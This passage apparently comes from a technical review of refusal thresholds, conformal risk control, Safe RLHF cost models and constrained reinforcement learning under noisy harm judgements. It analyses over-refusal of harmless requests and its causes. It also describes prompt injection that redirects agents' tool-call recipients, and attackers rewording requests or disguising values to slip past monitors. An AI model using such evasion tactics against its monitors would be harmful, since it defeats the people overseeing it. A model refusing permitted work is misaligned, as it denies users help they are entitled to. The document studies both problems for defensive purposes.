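The scores are equally good in every row, so the extra refusals come entirely from the owner's uncertainty about where to put the threshold. Results also vary widely around the medians by chance. With 99 examples and the average guarantee, one owner in twenty would block more than 24% of harmless requests, because a single unusually low-scoring example sets the threshold.

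Rounding also affects the false positive rate. With 198 examples, the rule still allows no misses, and the median false positive rate is 9.6%. With 199, it allows one miss, and the median falls to 5.4%.

Collecting enough harmful examples is difficult when harm is rare. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, a developer would have to label about a million random requests to find 99 harmful ones, and about three million to find 299. Developers can write harmful examples themselves, but those may not be exchangeable with the harmful requests real users send.

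### Choosing which error to limit

A conformal guarantee limits only the type of error the owner chooses, so noise increases the other type. In the normal model, a 1% limit on false positives gives a recall of 95% when s is 0.25 but only 37% when s is 0.5. Under such a limit, a shortage of harmless examples makes the system less cautious, and with fewer than 99 the owner could not block anything and still guarantee the limit. Harmless examples are usually easy to find, however.

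Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on monitors that check a language model's output as the model generates it. The monitors' scores measure safety, so a monitor raises an alarm when its score falls below a threshold. The tests used two collections of harmful and harmless outputs. The first contains conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, and the score was the probability Llama Guard gave that the conversation so far was safe. The second is FineHarm, and the score came from a small Qwen model that other researchers had trained on FineHarm to detect harm token by token.

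False alarms stayed within the chosen limit on both collections. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in FineHarm, but its recall on the conversations stayed below 80%. The guarantee held equally well for the stronger and weaker scores because it did not cover recall.

The difference was larger in a test on mathematics problems. Schirmer and colleagues monitored solutions by Mistral 7B, a small model that solved only 26% of the problems. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. Using Mistral's confidence in its own words needed no separate model, but caught only about half.

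The simple monitors often caught fewer wrong solutions than the more complex method of Sadhuka and colleagues, but they caught them earlier, after about half of the steps.

When Schirmer and colleagues limited missed errors instead, tight limits led to many false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral, possibly because Claude made fewer mistakes from which to set the threshold. Its mistakes may also have been harder to detect.

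To reduce these problems, the scores have to separate the two groups better. Temperature scaling would not help, because it keeps the scores in the same order. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra reward for a wide gap in confidence between promising and unpromising points in its reasoning. This reduced the average calibration error on mathematics tests to 9.1%, from 13.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning, with almost no loss of accuracy. They report that the confidence scores also made conformal risk control more efficient.

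### Noisy judges

Many developers use a language model to judge other models' answers. A judge can give the same answer a different mark each time, and each mark requires another call to the model. In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed conformal methods for judges with these limitations. Their judge marks an answer from 0 to 100, and a gate releases or withholds the answer based on the mark. During calibration, they measure factual errors by comparing answers with reference answers. Once they have set the threshold, the gate uses only the mark.

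Their first method divides the calibration examples into batches and repeatedly resamples each batch, a technique called bootstrapping. This reduces the number of calls to the model, but it can also make the rule stricter, because the correction for the unknown next case now depends on the number of batches:

average error of the batches × G / (G + 1) + 1 / (G + 1) ≤ a

where G is the number of batches. With 1,000 examples in ten batches, the lowest limit the rule can meet is 1/11, or 9%. Without batches, the same examples could support a limit of 0.1%.

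A second method gives the examples in each batch random weights, which smooths out the jumps that rounding causes. On a set of ambiguous questions, all the methods stayed within their limits. Random weighting brought the average error closest to the limit and gave the threshold that varied least between calibration sets. The ordinary and bootstrapped methods were more conservative. With a steadier threshold, fewer borderline answers are released after one calibration and withheld after the next, but the judge is no better at recognising errors.

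### Separate limits for separate risks

An overall limit can also hide a serious risk among many minor ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as an email's recipient and text. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or message to make the agent send money to the wrong account. Text from an untrusted source may be acceptable in the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient.

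Target fields, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of all fields in the tests. If every error occurred in target fields, a 1% limit across all fields would allow errors in about 8% of target fields. In one benchmark, a system with an overall limit of 10% had an error rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate limit and threshold for each type of field. Their score compares a field's similarity to untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. They replayed recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with these results:

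| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless fields changed or blocked | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| One fixed threshold | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% |
| Conformal threshold for each type of field | 0% | 30.6% | 9.9% |

The safest method was also by far the most cautious. Much of that caution comes from a weak score, which is higher for a randomly chosen corrupted target field than for a randomly chosen clean one only 71% of the time. When the system restored a trusted value instead of rejecting the call, it completed 25.2% of tasks. The replayed agents could not try another way to finish a task after a refusal, so a live agent might do better.

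Dividing the data into types leaves fewer examples of each. Passwords and other credentials appeared between 0 and 22 times in each calibration set, far too few for a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues combined credentials with targets and commands and calibrated one threshold for the group, instead of blocking every credential. No corrupted credential got through in their tests, but the guarantee covers only the group as a whole.

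The limit in these tests applies to all fields of a given type, including those nobody attacked. Between 85% and 94% of target fields were under attack, so including the rest made little difference to the results for targets. If only 0.5% were under attack, a system could allow everything and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a variant that calibrates only on attacked fields, whose guarantee does not depend on how common attacks are.

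### Targets that no method can certify

Some limits force a system to refuse a minimum share of requests even if its scores are perfect. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a limit on the share of released outputs that are wrong. If a model is wrong at a rate m, and the limit a is lower than m, the system must withhold at least this share of outputs:

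minimum share withheld = (m − a) / (1 − a)

The same formula applies to harmful requests. If 10% of the requests about a subject are harmful, and at most 1% of the answered requests may be harmful, the system must refuse at least 9.1% of all requests about that subject. With perfect scores, all of these refusals would be correct. If the scores carried no information, 10% of the answered requests would be harmful however the system chose them, so it would have to refuse everything. Refusals above the minimum therefore come from errors in the scores or from the method that sets the threshold.

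Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. The tasks included answering questions and extracting names from text, and the models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The standard method certified only 51 combinations at the required 90% confidence, mostly because the models made too many errors. On one set of questions, they were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% limit would have required withholding at least 78% of answers.

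The statistical method also mattered. A method that adapts to how much the errors vary certified 80 combinations using the same data and scores. On the 51 that both methods certified, it withheld 6.2% of outputs on average, compared with 7.6% for the standard method. Its certificates were still much stricter than the owner had asked for, since only one of 409 failed over five random splits, although the method permits up to 10% to fail.

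### Moving away from a safe policy

Conformal methods can also set how quickly an agent may change its behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action. One is known to be safe enough, and the other has been optimised for performance but is untested.

Suppose a safe policy gives detailed answers to medical questions 10% of the time and cautious answers the rest of the time. A new policy gives detailed answers 80% of the time. The method limits each action to β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to one:

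controlled probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability)

If β is 2, the limit for detailed answers is 20%. Cautious answers keep the 20% probability they have under the new policy, so after rescaling, each kind of answer has a probability of 50%. A β of 8 or more leaves the new policy unchanged, and a low enough β restores the safe policy.

The method chooses β using records of what happened under the safe policy. It weights each record by how much more often the controlled policy would take that action than the safe policy. At a β of 2, a record of a detailed answer counts five times, because the probability of that answer rises from 10% to 50%. The method then adds an imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and the highest weight. It starts with a low β and raises it until the estimated harm would exceed the limit.

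This makes the agent cautious when it has little experience. Suppose the limit is 2% and there are 100 harmless records, ten of them detailed answers. With β = 2, the imaginary record alone raises the estimated harm to 5/105, or 4.8%, so the assistant could increase detailed answers only to about 20%. With 1,000 harmless records in the same proportions, it could adopt the new policy in full.

The proof by Prinster and colleagues guarantees the user's limit plus a term that grows with how much β would change if one record were replaced. If harm ranges from 0 to 1, the user's limit is 10% and β would change by 2% on average, the guaranteed limit is 11.8%.

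Policy control was tested on two kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose which data to collect while avoiding records that broke a constraint. On three datasets, the method kept violations at the 20% limit, and in some cases the learner's predictions were better than without the limit. In the second, a small language model searched for sequences in an artificial problem resembling the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Limits above 60% slightly improved the search, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

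A third experiment used a related method to remove false claims from answers to medical questions. The method kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

These experiments show that a safety limit can improve performance when unsafe actions are also unproductive. They don't show the same for an assistant, where a harmful answer may be exactly what the user wanted. The method also has to approximate its weights, because calculating them exactly takes too much computation. The guarantee holds only on average across many situations, and it assumes that the kinds of situation the agent meets do not change.

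### Relaxing after safe outcomes

Another approach keeps adjusting the threshold while the system is in use. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a simple update after each decision:

next threshold = current threshold + η × (a − loss)

Here η is the step size and a is the limit on the average loss. For an AI assistant, the loss could be 1 if the system answers a harmful request and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 1% and a step size of 0.05, a safe outcome raises the threshold by 0.0005 and a harmful one lowers it by 0.0495, so it takes 99 safe outcomes to offset one harmful outcome. A refusal also counts as a safe outcome, so a system that has become too strict gradually becomes less strict, although it gets no feedback on whether its refusals were necessary.

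The method does not need exchangeability. It needs only a setting that is safe enough if the system stays there for K steps. A robot may need several steps to move out of someone's way, but blocking every request prevents harm immediately, so K is 1. The average loss after t decisions is then at most

a + ((first threshold − safe threshold) / η + K) / t

If the threshold starts at 0.50, and a threshold of zero blocks everything, the bound in the example above is 2.1% after 1,000 decisions and 1.1% after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

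Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians whose movements had been recorded. They compared it with a method that draws a region around each person's predicted path and expands the regions after a wrong prediction.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 seconds | Yes |
| Expanding regions | 24.7 to 27.2 seconds | Yes |
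| Update rule, lowest step size | 20.0 seconds | Yes |
| Update rule, three higher step sizes | 16.2 to 17.4 seconds | No |
| Always very cautious | Never | No |

The robot with expanding regions often stopped because of a wrong prediction about someone far away who was not in its path. The update rule avoids this because it responds to the outcomes of decisions instead of to every prediction error. Standing still was not always safe, since pedestrians sometimes walked into the robot.

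In a simulated factory, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and could drop at most 5% of them. The rule performed as well as a planner that knew the best speed for that limit in advance. In simulated share trading, the rule stayed within its loss limit and earned good returns when forecasts were useful. A method that adjusted prediction intervals was so conservative that its losses were far below the limit and it missed some of the available gains. All three tests were simulations in which the outcome of each decision was soon known.

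### Changed traffic and adversarial users

A fixed conformal threshold loses its guarantee when requests change. If 5% of harmful requests are now of a new kind that the system never catches, a miss rate of 1% rises to about 6%. Rahman and colleagues show that, in general, the error can exceed its limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. The system's owner rarely knows this distance, so the usual remedy is to recalibrate on new examples.

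Kotte found that thresholds calibrated on one dataset exceeded their 10% error limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new items, so any method that met the limit would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs.

If an owner knows how the mix of requests has changed, weighting the old examples can restore the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give more weight to types that have become more common, and also give a weight to the unknown next request. This can make the system much stricter towards those types. Suppose the weights of 300 harmful examples add up to 300, and one type of harmful request is four times as common as before, so it has a weight of 4. The lowest limit the system can meet for that type is 4/304, or 1.3%. With a 1% limit, it would have to block every request that looks like that type, including harmless ones. Weighting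 does not help with a type that was missing from the examples.

Attackers can also reword a request until it gets a low score. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of ten will succeed 9.6% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an owner can allow for this by calibrating on the worst version of each example within a defined set of changes. In the normal model with s at 0.25, suppose all the noise comes from wording and attackers can try ten wordings. Keeping their overall success rate at 1% would raise the false positive rate for harmless users from 4.7% to 18%. The protection would cover only the kinds of rewording the owner had anticipated.

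Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem. When attackers avoided leaving the value they wanted in readable text, a threshold calibrated on ordinary attacks let corrupted values through in 4.8% of all target fields on average and in 60% in the worst case. Recalibration reduced this to 0.04%, but because the score had become almost useless, the system changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields. When the value was present but disguised, a score based on short character sequences reduced the share of harmless fields changed or blocked to 64%.

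The update rule of Lekeufack and colleagues keeps its long-run guarantee even against an adversary, but the adversary can exploit how the rule reacts. In the earlier example, ten successful attacks in a row would lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.005. The system would then refuse almost everyone, and the threshold would return to 0.50 only after 990 safe outcomes.

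## Noisy harm judgements in the training of language models

Recalibration and conformal methods work on a harm score and a threshold, which an owner can adjust after training. An assistant's own refusals have no such threshold. The assistant learns to refuse from example refusals, from people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a cost model, a separate model that scores answers for harm. It also learns the errors in these judgements, and developers usually have to retrain it to remove them.

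### How a wrong label becomes a habit

In the simplest kind of training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. The model learns to refuse about as often as the examples did after similar requests. Suppose annotators label a share e₀ of harmless requests as harmful and a share e₁ of harmful requests as harmless. For requests with a true probability p of being harmful, the model then learns this:

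refusal probability = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × p

If both error rates are 10%, the refusal probability is 10% even for requests that are certainly harmless. An assistant that samples its words according to their probabilities will refuse one in ten of these requests. An assistant that always gives its most probable reply will refuse none of them, because its threshold for refusing is in effect 50%, and equal error rates don't change that. Unequal error rates do change the threshold. For example, if e₀ is 20% and e₁ is 5%, this assistant refuses any request with at least a 40% chance of being harmful.

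The formula assumes that errors are random among similar requests. If annotators mislabel nearly every harmless request that contains the word "kill", e₀ is close to one for those requests, and the assistant will refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, no matter how it picks its words.

### Disagreement about harm

Wrong labels are common among borderline requests. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models, to which a group of three classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Six university students then labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels. Their labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the 1,275 prompts in the final collection, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If the new labels are right, models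 trained on the old ones learned slightly too little caution overall, although they also learned to refuse many harmless requests.

The new labels contain errors too. On prompts that several students labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator marked a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back as "completely harmful", which others might dispute. The new labels were still better for training. When Ferrao and colleagues changed only the labels, the F1 score of a classifier trained on these prompts rose from 0.800 to 0.811, and to 0.822 when they also supplied the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted.

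Some disagreement about harm looks like noise around a shared standard. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports two rounds of labelling on 400 items from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which is used to train assistants. The rounds produced almost the same number of harmful labels, 162 and 170, but the labels often differed on which items were harmful, with a kappa of only 0.50. Averaging several people's labels would reduce this kind of noise.

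Annotators also disagree because some are stricter than others. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that one annotator marked 161 pairs of prompts and answers as harmful, while another marked 103 of the same pairs. Most of the disputed pairs combined a malicious prompt with a safe answer. A model trained on the first annotator's labels would learn to treat many of those safe answers as harmful.

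*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the prompt when they should judge the answer. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote some. Annotators may also hold different values. Better annotator training and quality control can reduce misunderstandings, and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count. Taking a majority vote hides which of these causes led to the disagreement.

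Written guidelines can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's answers before they had guidelines and about 3% afterwards. Some disagreements depended on what an annotator noticed. An annotator with an East Asian background flagged a sentence that made a man called Tanaka a ninja, but a North African annotator did not. Agreement can be high when the guidelines are detailed and the prompts are plainly dangerous. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), all three trained annotators agreed on the label for 92% of 3,000 answers.

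### Safe RLHF

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single comparison covers both helpfulness and harm, annotators must decide for themselves how to weigh one against the other.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe. Pairs of annotators agreed on safety 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Even 66.5% agreement means that each annotator is wrong about 21% of the time, if they choose between two options and make independent errors.

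The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives each answer a cost, C. A positive cost means unsafe and a negative one means safe. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −ln σ(C_worse − C_better) − ln σ(s_worse × C_worse) − ln σ(s_better × C_better)

where "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the two answers in the right order, and the other two put each answer on the correct side of zero. Unlike the cost critics used for other kinds of agent, this model judges a finished answer.

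The assistant then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a weight that changes during training:

objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more, and when it is below, λ falls, so the weight doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In tests of seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

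Random errors in the cost scores mostly cancel in the average, so noise alone does not make the limit much stricter. A bias that adds 0.5 to every score does make it stricter, because the assistant must then lower its true average cost by another 0.5. An error confined to one subject may hardly affect the average but can still train the assistant to refuse. Suppose a helpful answer to the Python question has a reward of 2 and a refusal has a reward of 0. Both are safe and should have a cost of −1, but the cost model gives the helpful answer a cost of 0.8 because of the word "kill". Apart from the limit, which is the same for both, the training objective is 2 − 0.8λ for the helpful answer and λ for the refusal. The assistant learns to refuse once λ exceeds about 1.1. With the correct cost, it would not learn to refuse at any value of λ.

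How large this error must be to cause a refusal therefore depends on λ, which depends on how much harm the assistant causes elsewhere. If it often gives dangerous answers about weapons, λ rises, and the misjudged answer about Python is penalized more too. Noise can also have the opposite effect, since training rewards the assistant for finding answers whose harm the model underestimates.

Safe RLHF made its test model both safer and more helpful. Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, that fell to 2.5%. The model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. But the test prompts were largely about categories of harm or attempts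 to provoke bad answers, so we can learn little from them about how often the model refuses ordinary questions.

### A safe answer with a positive cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero. Imagine two answers that annotators have labelled safe. The first is very safe and has a cost of −0.9. The second is slightly worse, and its cost is C. If training includes n comparisons between them and counts the second answer's safety label k times, the terms that involve C are

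loss = −n × ln σ(C + 0.9) − k × ln σ(−C)

The comparisons push C up to separate the answers, and the label pushes it down. The two forces balance when

n / k = σ(C) × (1 + exp(C + 0.9))

The right side is 1.73 when C is zero, so C is positive when there are more than 1.73 comparisons per use of the label. Pandit and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels, since five answers have five labels but form ten pairs. With two comparisons per use, C is about 0.1, and the cost model rates a safe answer as unsafe. This error would be a bias, because collecting more answers to the same prompt would make it worse.

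The result depends on counting each label only once per answer. In the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so n and k are equal. The balance is then at C = −0.45, and the safe answer is still scored as safe. The example shows a real danger for developers who weight comparisons too heavily, but it doesn't show that Safe RLHF weights them too heavily.

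The evidence that the cost model reacts to keywords is stronger. Pandit and colleagues gave Safe RLHF's cost model a request for help with a scene in a novel where a character picks a lock, along with an answer that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The model gave the answer a cost of 0.80. It also gave a cost of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If such scores guide training, even a correct refusal can count as harmful when it names the danger.

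Their own cost model learns from labels alone. They trained a version of Llama 2 on 2,500 prompts and answers marked safe or unsafe, including safe answers with alarming words. Its score runs from 0 to 1. They also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

objective = average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

The penalty is zero when the average cost is within the limit. If λ is high enough, the best policy's average cost, as estimated by the cost model, can exceed the limit by only a small amount.

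To compare the cost models, Pandit and colleagues had both judge 1,000 answers written by Safe RLHF's assistant, which human experts also reviewed.

| Cost model | Answers it called safe | Of these, safe according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 |

Both models were right about 91% of the time when they called an answer safe, but the older one rated at least 628 safe answers as harmful. On XSTest, the older model found an acceptable answer to only 18 of the 250 harmless questions, compared with 225 for the new model and 221 for human judges. Dai and colleagues had measured their cost model's accuracy at about 86% on data like its training data, so unfamiliar text may explain much of this failure.

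The complete method produced better answers, though by a smaller margin. Over 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred its assistant to Safe RLHF's in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. On 120 prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the new cost model classified 106 of the new assistant's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. The two assistants differed in both the cost model and the penalty used to train them, so these tests don't show how much each change contributed.

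An earlier experiment provides some evidence against using labels alone. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less effectively than with their combined model. One possible reason is that comparisons distinguish a bad answer from a worse one, which gives the assistant a direction in which to improve, while a label just marks both as unsafe.

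Some of the new method's caution is deliberate. Its labels mark any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user intends, so even harm estimates that matched the labels perfectly would lead to the rejection of many legitimate answers. The strength of the penalty also matters. At a λ of 30, every test answer fell within the safe region, but many safe and potentially useful answers became much less helpful.

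### A limit with a confidence bound

An average cost measured on a few hundred answers may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore require the assistant to stay below the limit by a margin that grows with uncertainty. Their method, High-Confidence RLHF, uses this constraint during training:

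average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_n / √n

Here B is the number of answers in each training batch and n is the number of examples held back for a final safety test. The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the extra uncertainty in small samples. At 90% confidence, both are close to 1.28 for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. These factors make the margin wider than a single test would need, because training tries many versions of the assistant and some will look safe by chance.

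The table shows what the constraint requires at 90% confidence when the limit is zero. The numbers are invented, but the calculation uses their formula.

| Batch size | Safety examples | Standard deviation of cost | Highest average cost allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,000 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 64 | 100 | 2 | −1.8 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 4 | −2.9 |

The assistant must be more cautious when there is less data or the harm scores vary more, even if the true average harm is the same. After training, the method calculates a simpler bound from the held-back examples. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model, and the developers may have to keep using an earlier one.

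The standard deviation measures how much costs vary between prompts and answers. Noise in the cost model affects it only indirectly, by adding to this variation. If true costs have a standard deviation of 2 and independent noise adds 1.5, the total is 2.5, and the requirement in the second row tightens from −1.5 to −1.8. A constant bias does not change the standard deviation. A cost model that rates every answer 1 point too low would let a harmful assistant pass, because the guarantee assumes that the learned costs are correct.

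The zero point of the cost scale is also uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels used in Safe RLHF. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave the differences between answers unchanged, so the training loss would stay the same. A limit of zero on such costs therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, High-Confidence RLHF never returned an assistant that exceeded the limit. This is consistent with its guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, although 30 successes rule out only rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues then tried five limits from 0 to −12, once each, on a larger model. High-Confidence RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

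The wider margin did not make answers less helpful in these experiments. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts from versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with each method. It rated the High-Confidence RLHF version more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. An assistant can stay helpful under a stricter limit if it can find answers that are both safe and useful. But the experiments did not separately count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a wider margin would be most likely to make the assistant less helpful.

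Later methods move some of this choice out of training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the assistant's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the assistant generates each answer. The owner again has a setting to adjust, but errors in the cost model remain.

### When the labels are right

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if every label is correct. Two studies from 2026 explain this in different ways. Lu and colleagues place the fault in how a model represents requests before safety training begins. When it learns to refuse a harmful request x, the change in its probability of refusing another request x′ depends on how similar the two are to the model:

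change in refusal probability of x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much training a model on one request affects its response to another. K was high between harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it. Learning to refuse a question about killing a person therefore makes the model more likely to refuse one about killing a Python process.

One proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. This stage trains the model on 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless ones from XSTest to push its internal representations of the two groups apart. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the share that Llama 3 8B answered rose from 59% to 85%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 93% to 91%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share answered rose from 34% to 71%. Adding the harmless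 prompts and suitable answers to the safety training instead raised Qwen's share to 53% and left Llama's at 59%. However, the refinement lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 45% to 39%.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, instead blame the stock sentences that begin most refusals in training data, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request." They trained models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests, and varied only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, tested on harmless questions from XSTest and the similar OKTest, and on harmful ones from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

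| Training response to a harmful request | Harmless questions answered (XSTest / OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% / 46% | 2% / 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% / 55% | 2% / 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% / 54% | 2% / 4% |
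| Reasons only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

The polite opening did almost as much damage as the stock sentence, even though it contains no refusal. A fixed opening seems to let the model connect a few alarming words with a standard reply, without learning what makes the request harmful. Removing the stock sentence made models slightly less safe on direct requests. But on four tests with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, models trained with the stock sentence gave harmful help 21% of the time, and those trained without it did so 20% of the time.

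Kim and Kim also added the stock refusal only to training responses where the request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. For "kill", the share fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three of the 50 questions.

The two explanations are compatible. Lu and colleagues changed the model's representations and kept the refusals the same, while Kim and Kim changed only the refusals. Both changes reduced false refusals, so neither the similarity of requests nor the wording of refusals can be the only cause. The model may learn a habit of refusing from a stock opening, and the similarity between harmless and harmful requests may determine how many harmless ones it refuses.

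Both studies point mainly to bias. In Lu and colleagues' account, the error has the same direction for every harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Kim and Kim found that training with stock refusals made the model's choice of first word less random, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded harmful. Its false refusals therefore became more consistent, so asking again would help less. Noise matters more for ordinary requests, such as the question about hurricanes. Training made a refusal possible for these requests but not the most likely reply, so chance can decide whether the model refuses.

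## Cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF takes its limit on average cost, and the multiplier that enforces the limit, from safe reinforcement learning. That field deals mostly with robots, vehicles and other agents that take many actions in a row, so the agents have to predict harm that may come many steps later. Noise in these predictions can make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how it uses the predictions.

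### The constrained decision process

A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward after each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for unsafe events and a limit on the total:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

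Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 each time it comes too close to a person. If the limit is an average cost of 10 per trip, the robot can come too close more than ten times on some trips, as long as the average stays within the limit.

The robot's cost critic, Q, predicts the total future cost of taking an action and then following the current policy. After each step, training moves the prediction towards a target:

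target = cost of this step + γ × Q(next state, next action)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives distant costs less weight. Because the target contains another of the critic's predictions, an error about a later state spreads to the states that lead to it.

A second critic predicts reward in the same way. The agent then learns to prefer actions with a high value of

predicted reward − λ × predicted cost

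where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of breaking the limit.

### How the multiplier overshoots

The usual rule for changing the multiplier adds up past violations:

next λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

Here η is the step size. The multiplier rises as long as the measured cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come down to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost below the limit.

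A delay before λ affects the cost makes this worse. Suppose that the cost readings are exact, the limit is 10, η is 0.05 and the robot's cost is 20 minus ten times the value of λ two updates earlier. A λ of 1 would hold the cost exactly at the limit. Starting from zero, λ instead climbs to 1.75. The cost drops to 2.5, a quarter of the limit, and later climbs back to almost 16. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the swings between violations and excessive caution in real training to such delays.

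Noise can add to the swings. If the readings in the example have a standard deviation of 3, each update also moves λ by a random amount of about 0.15, and two updates later this changes the robot's cost by about 1.5. These random changes keep restarting swings that would otherwise gradually die away.

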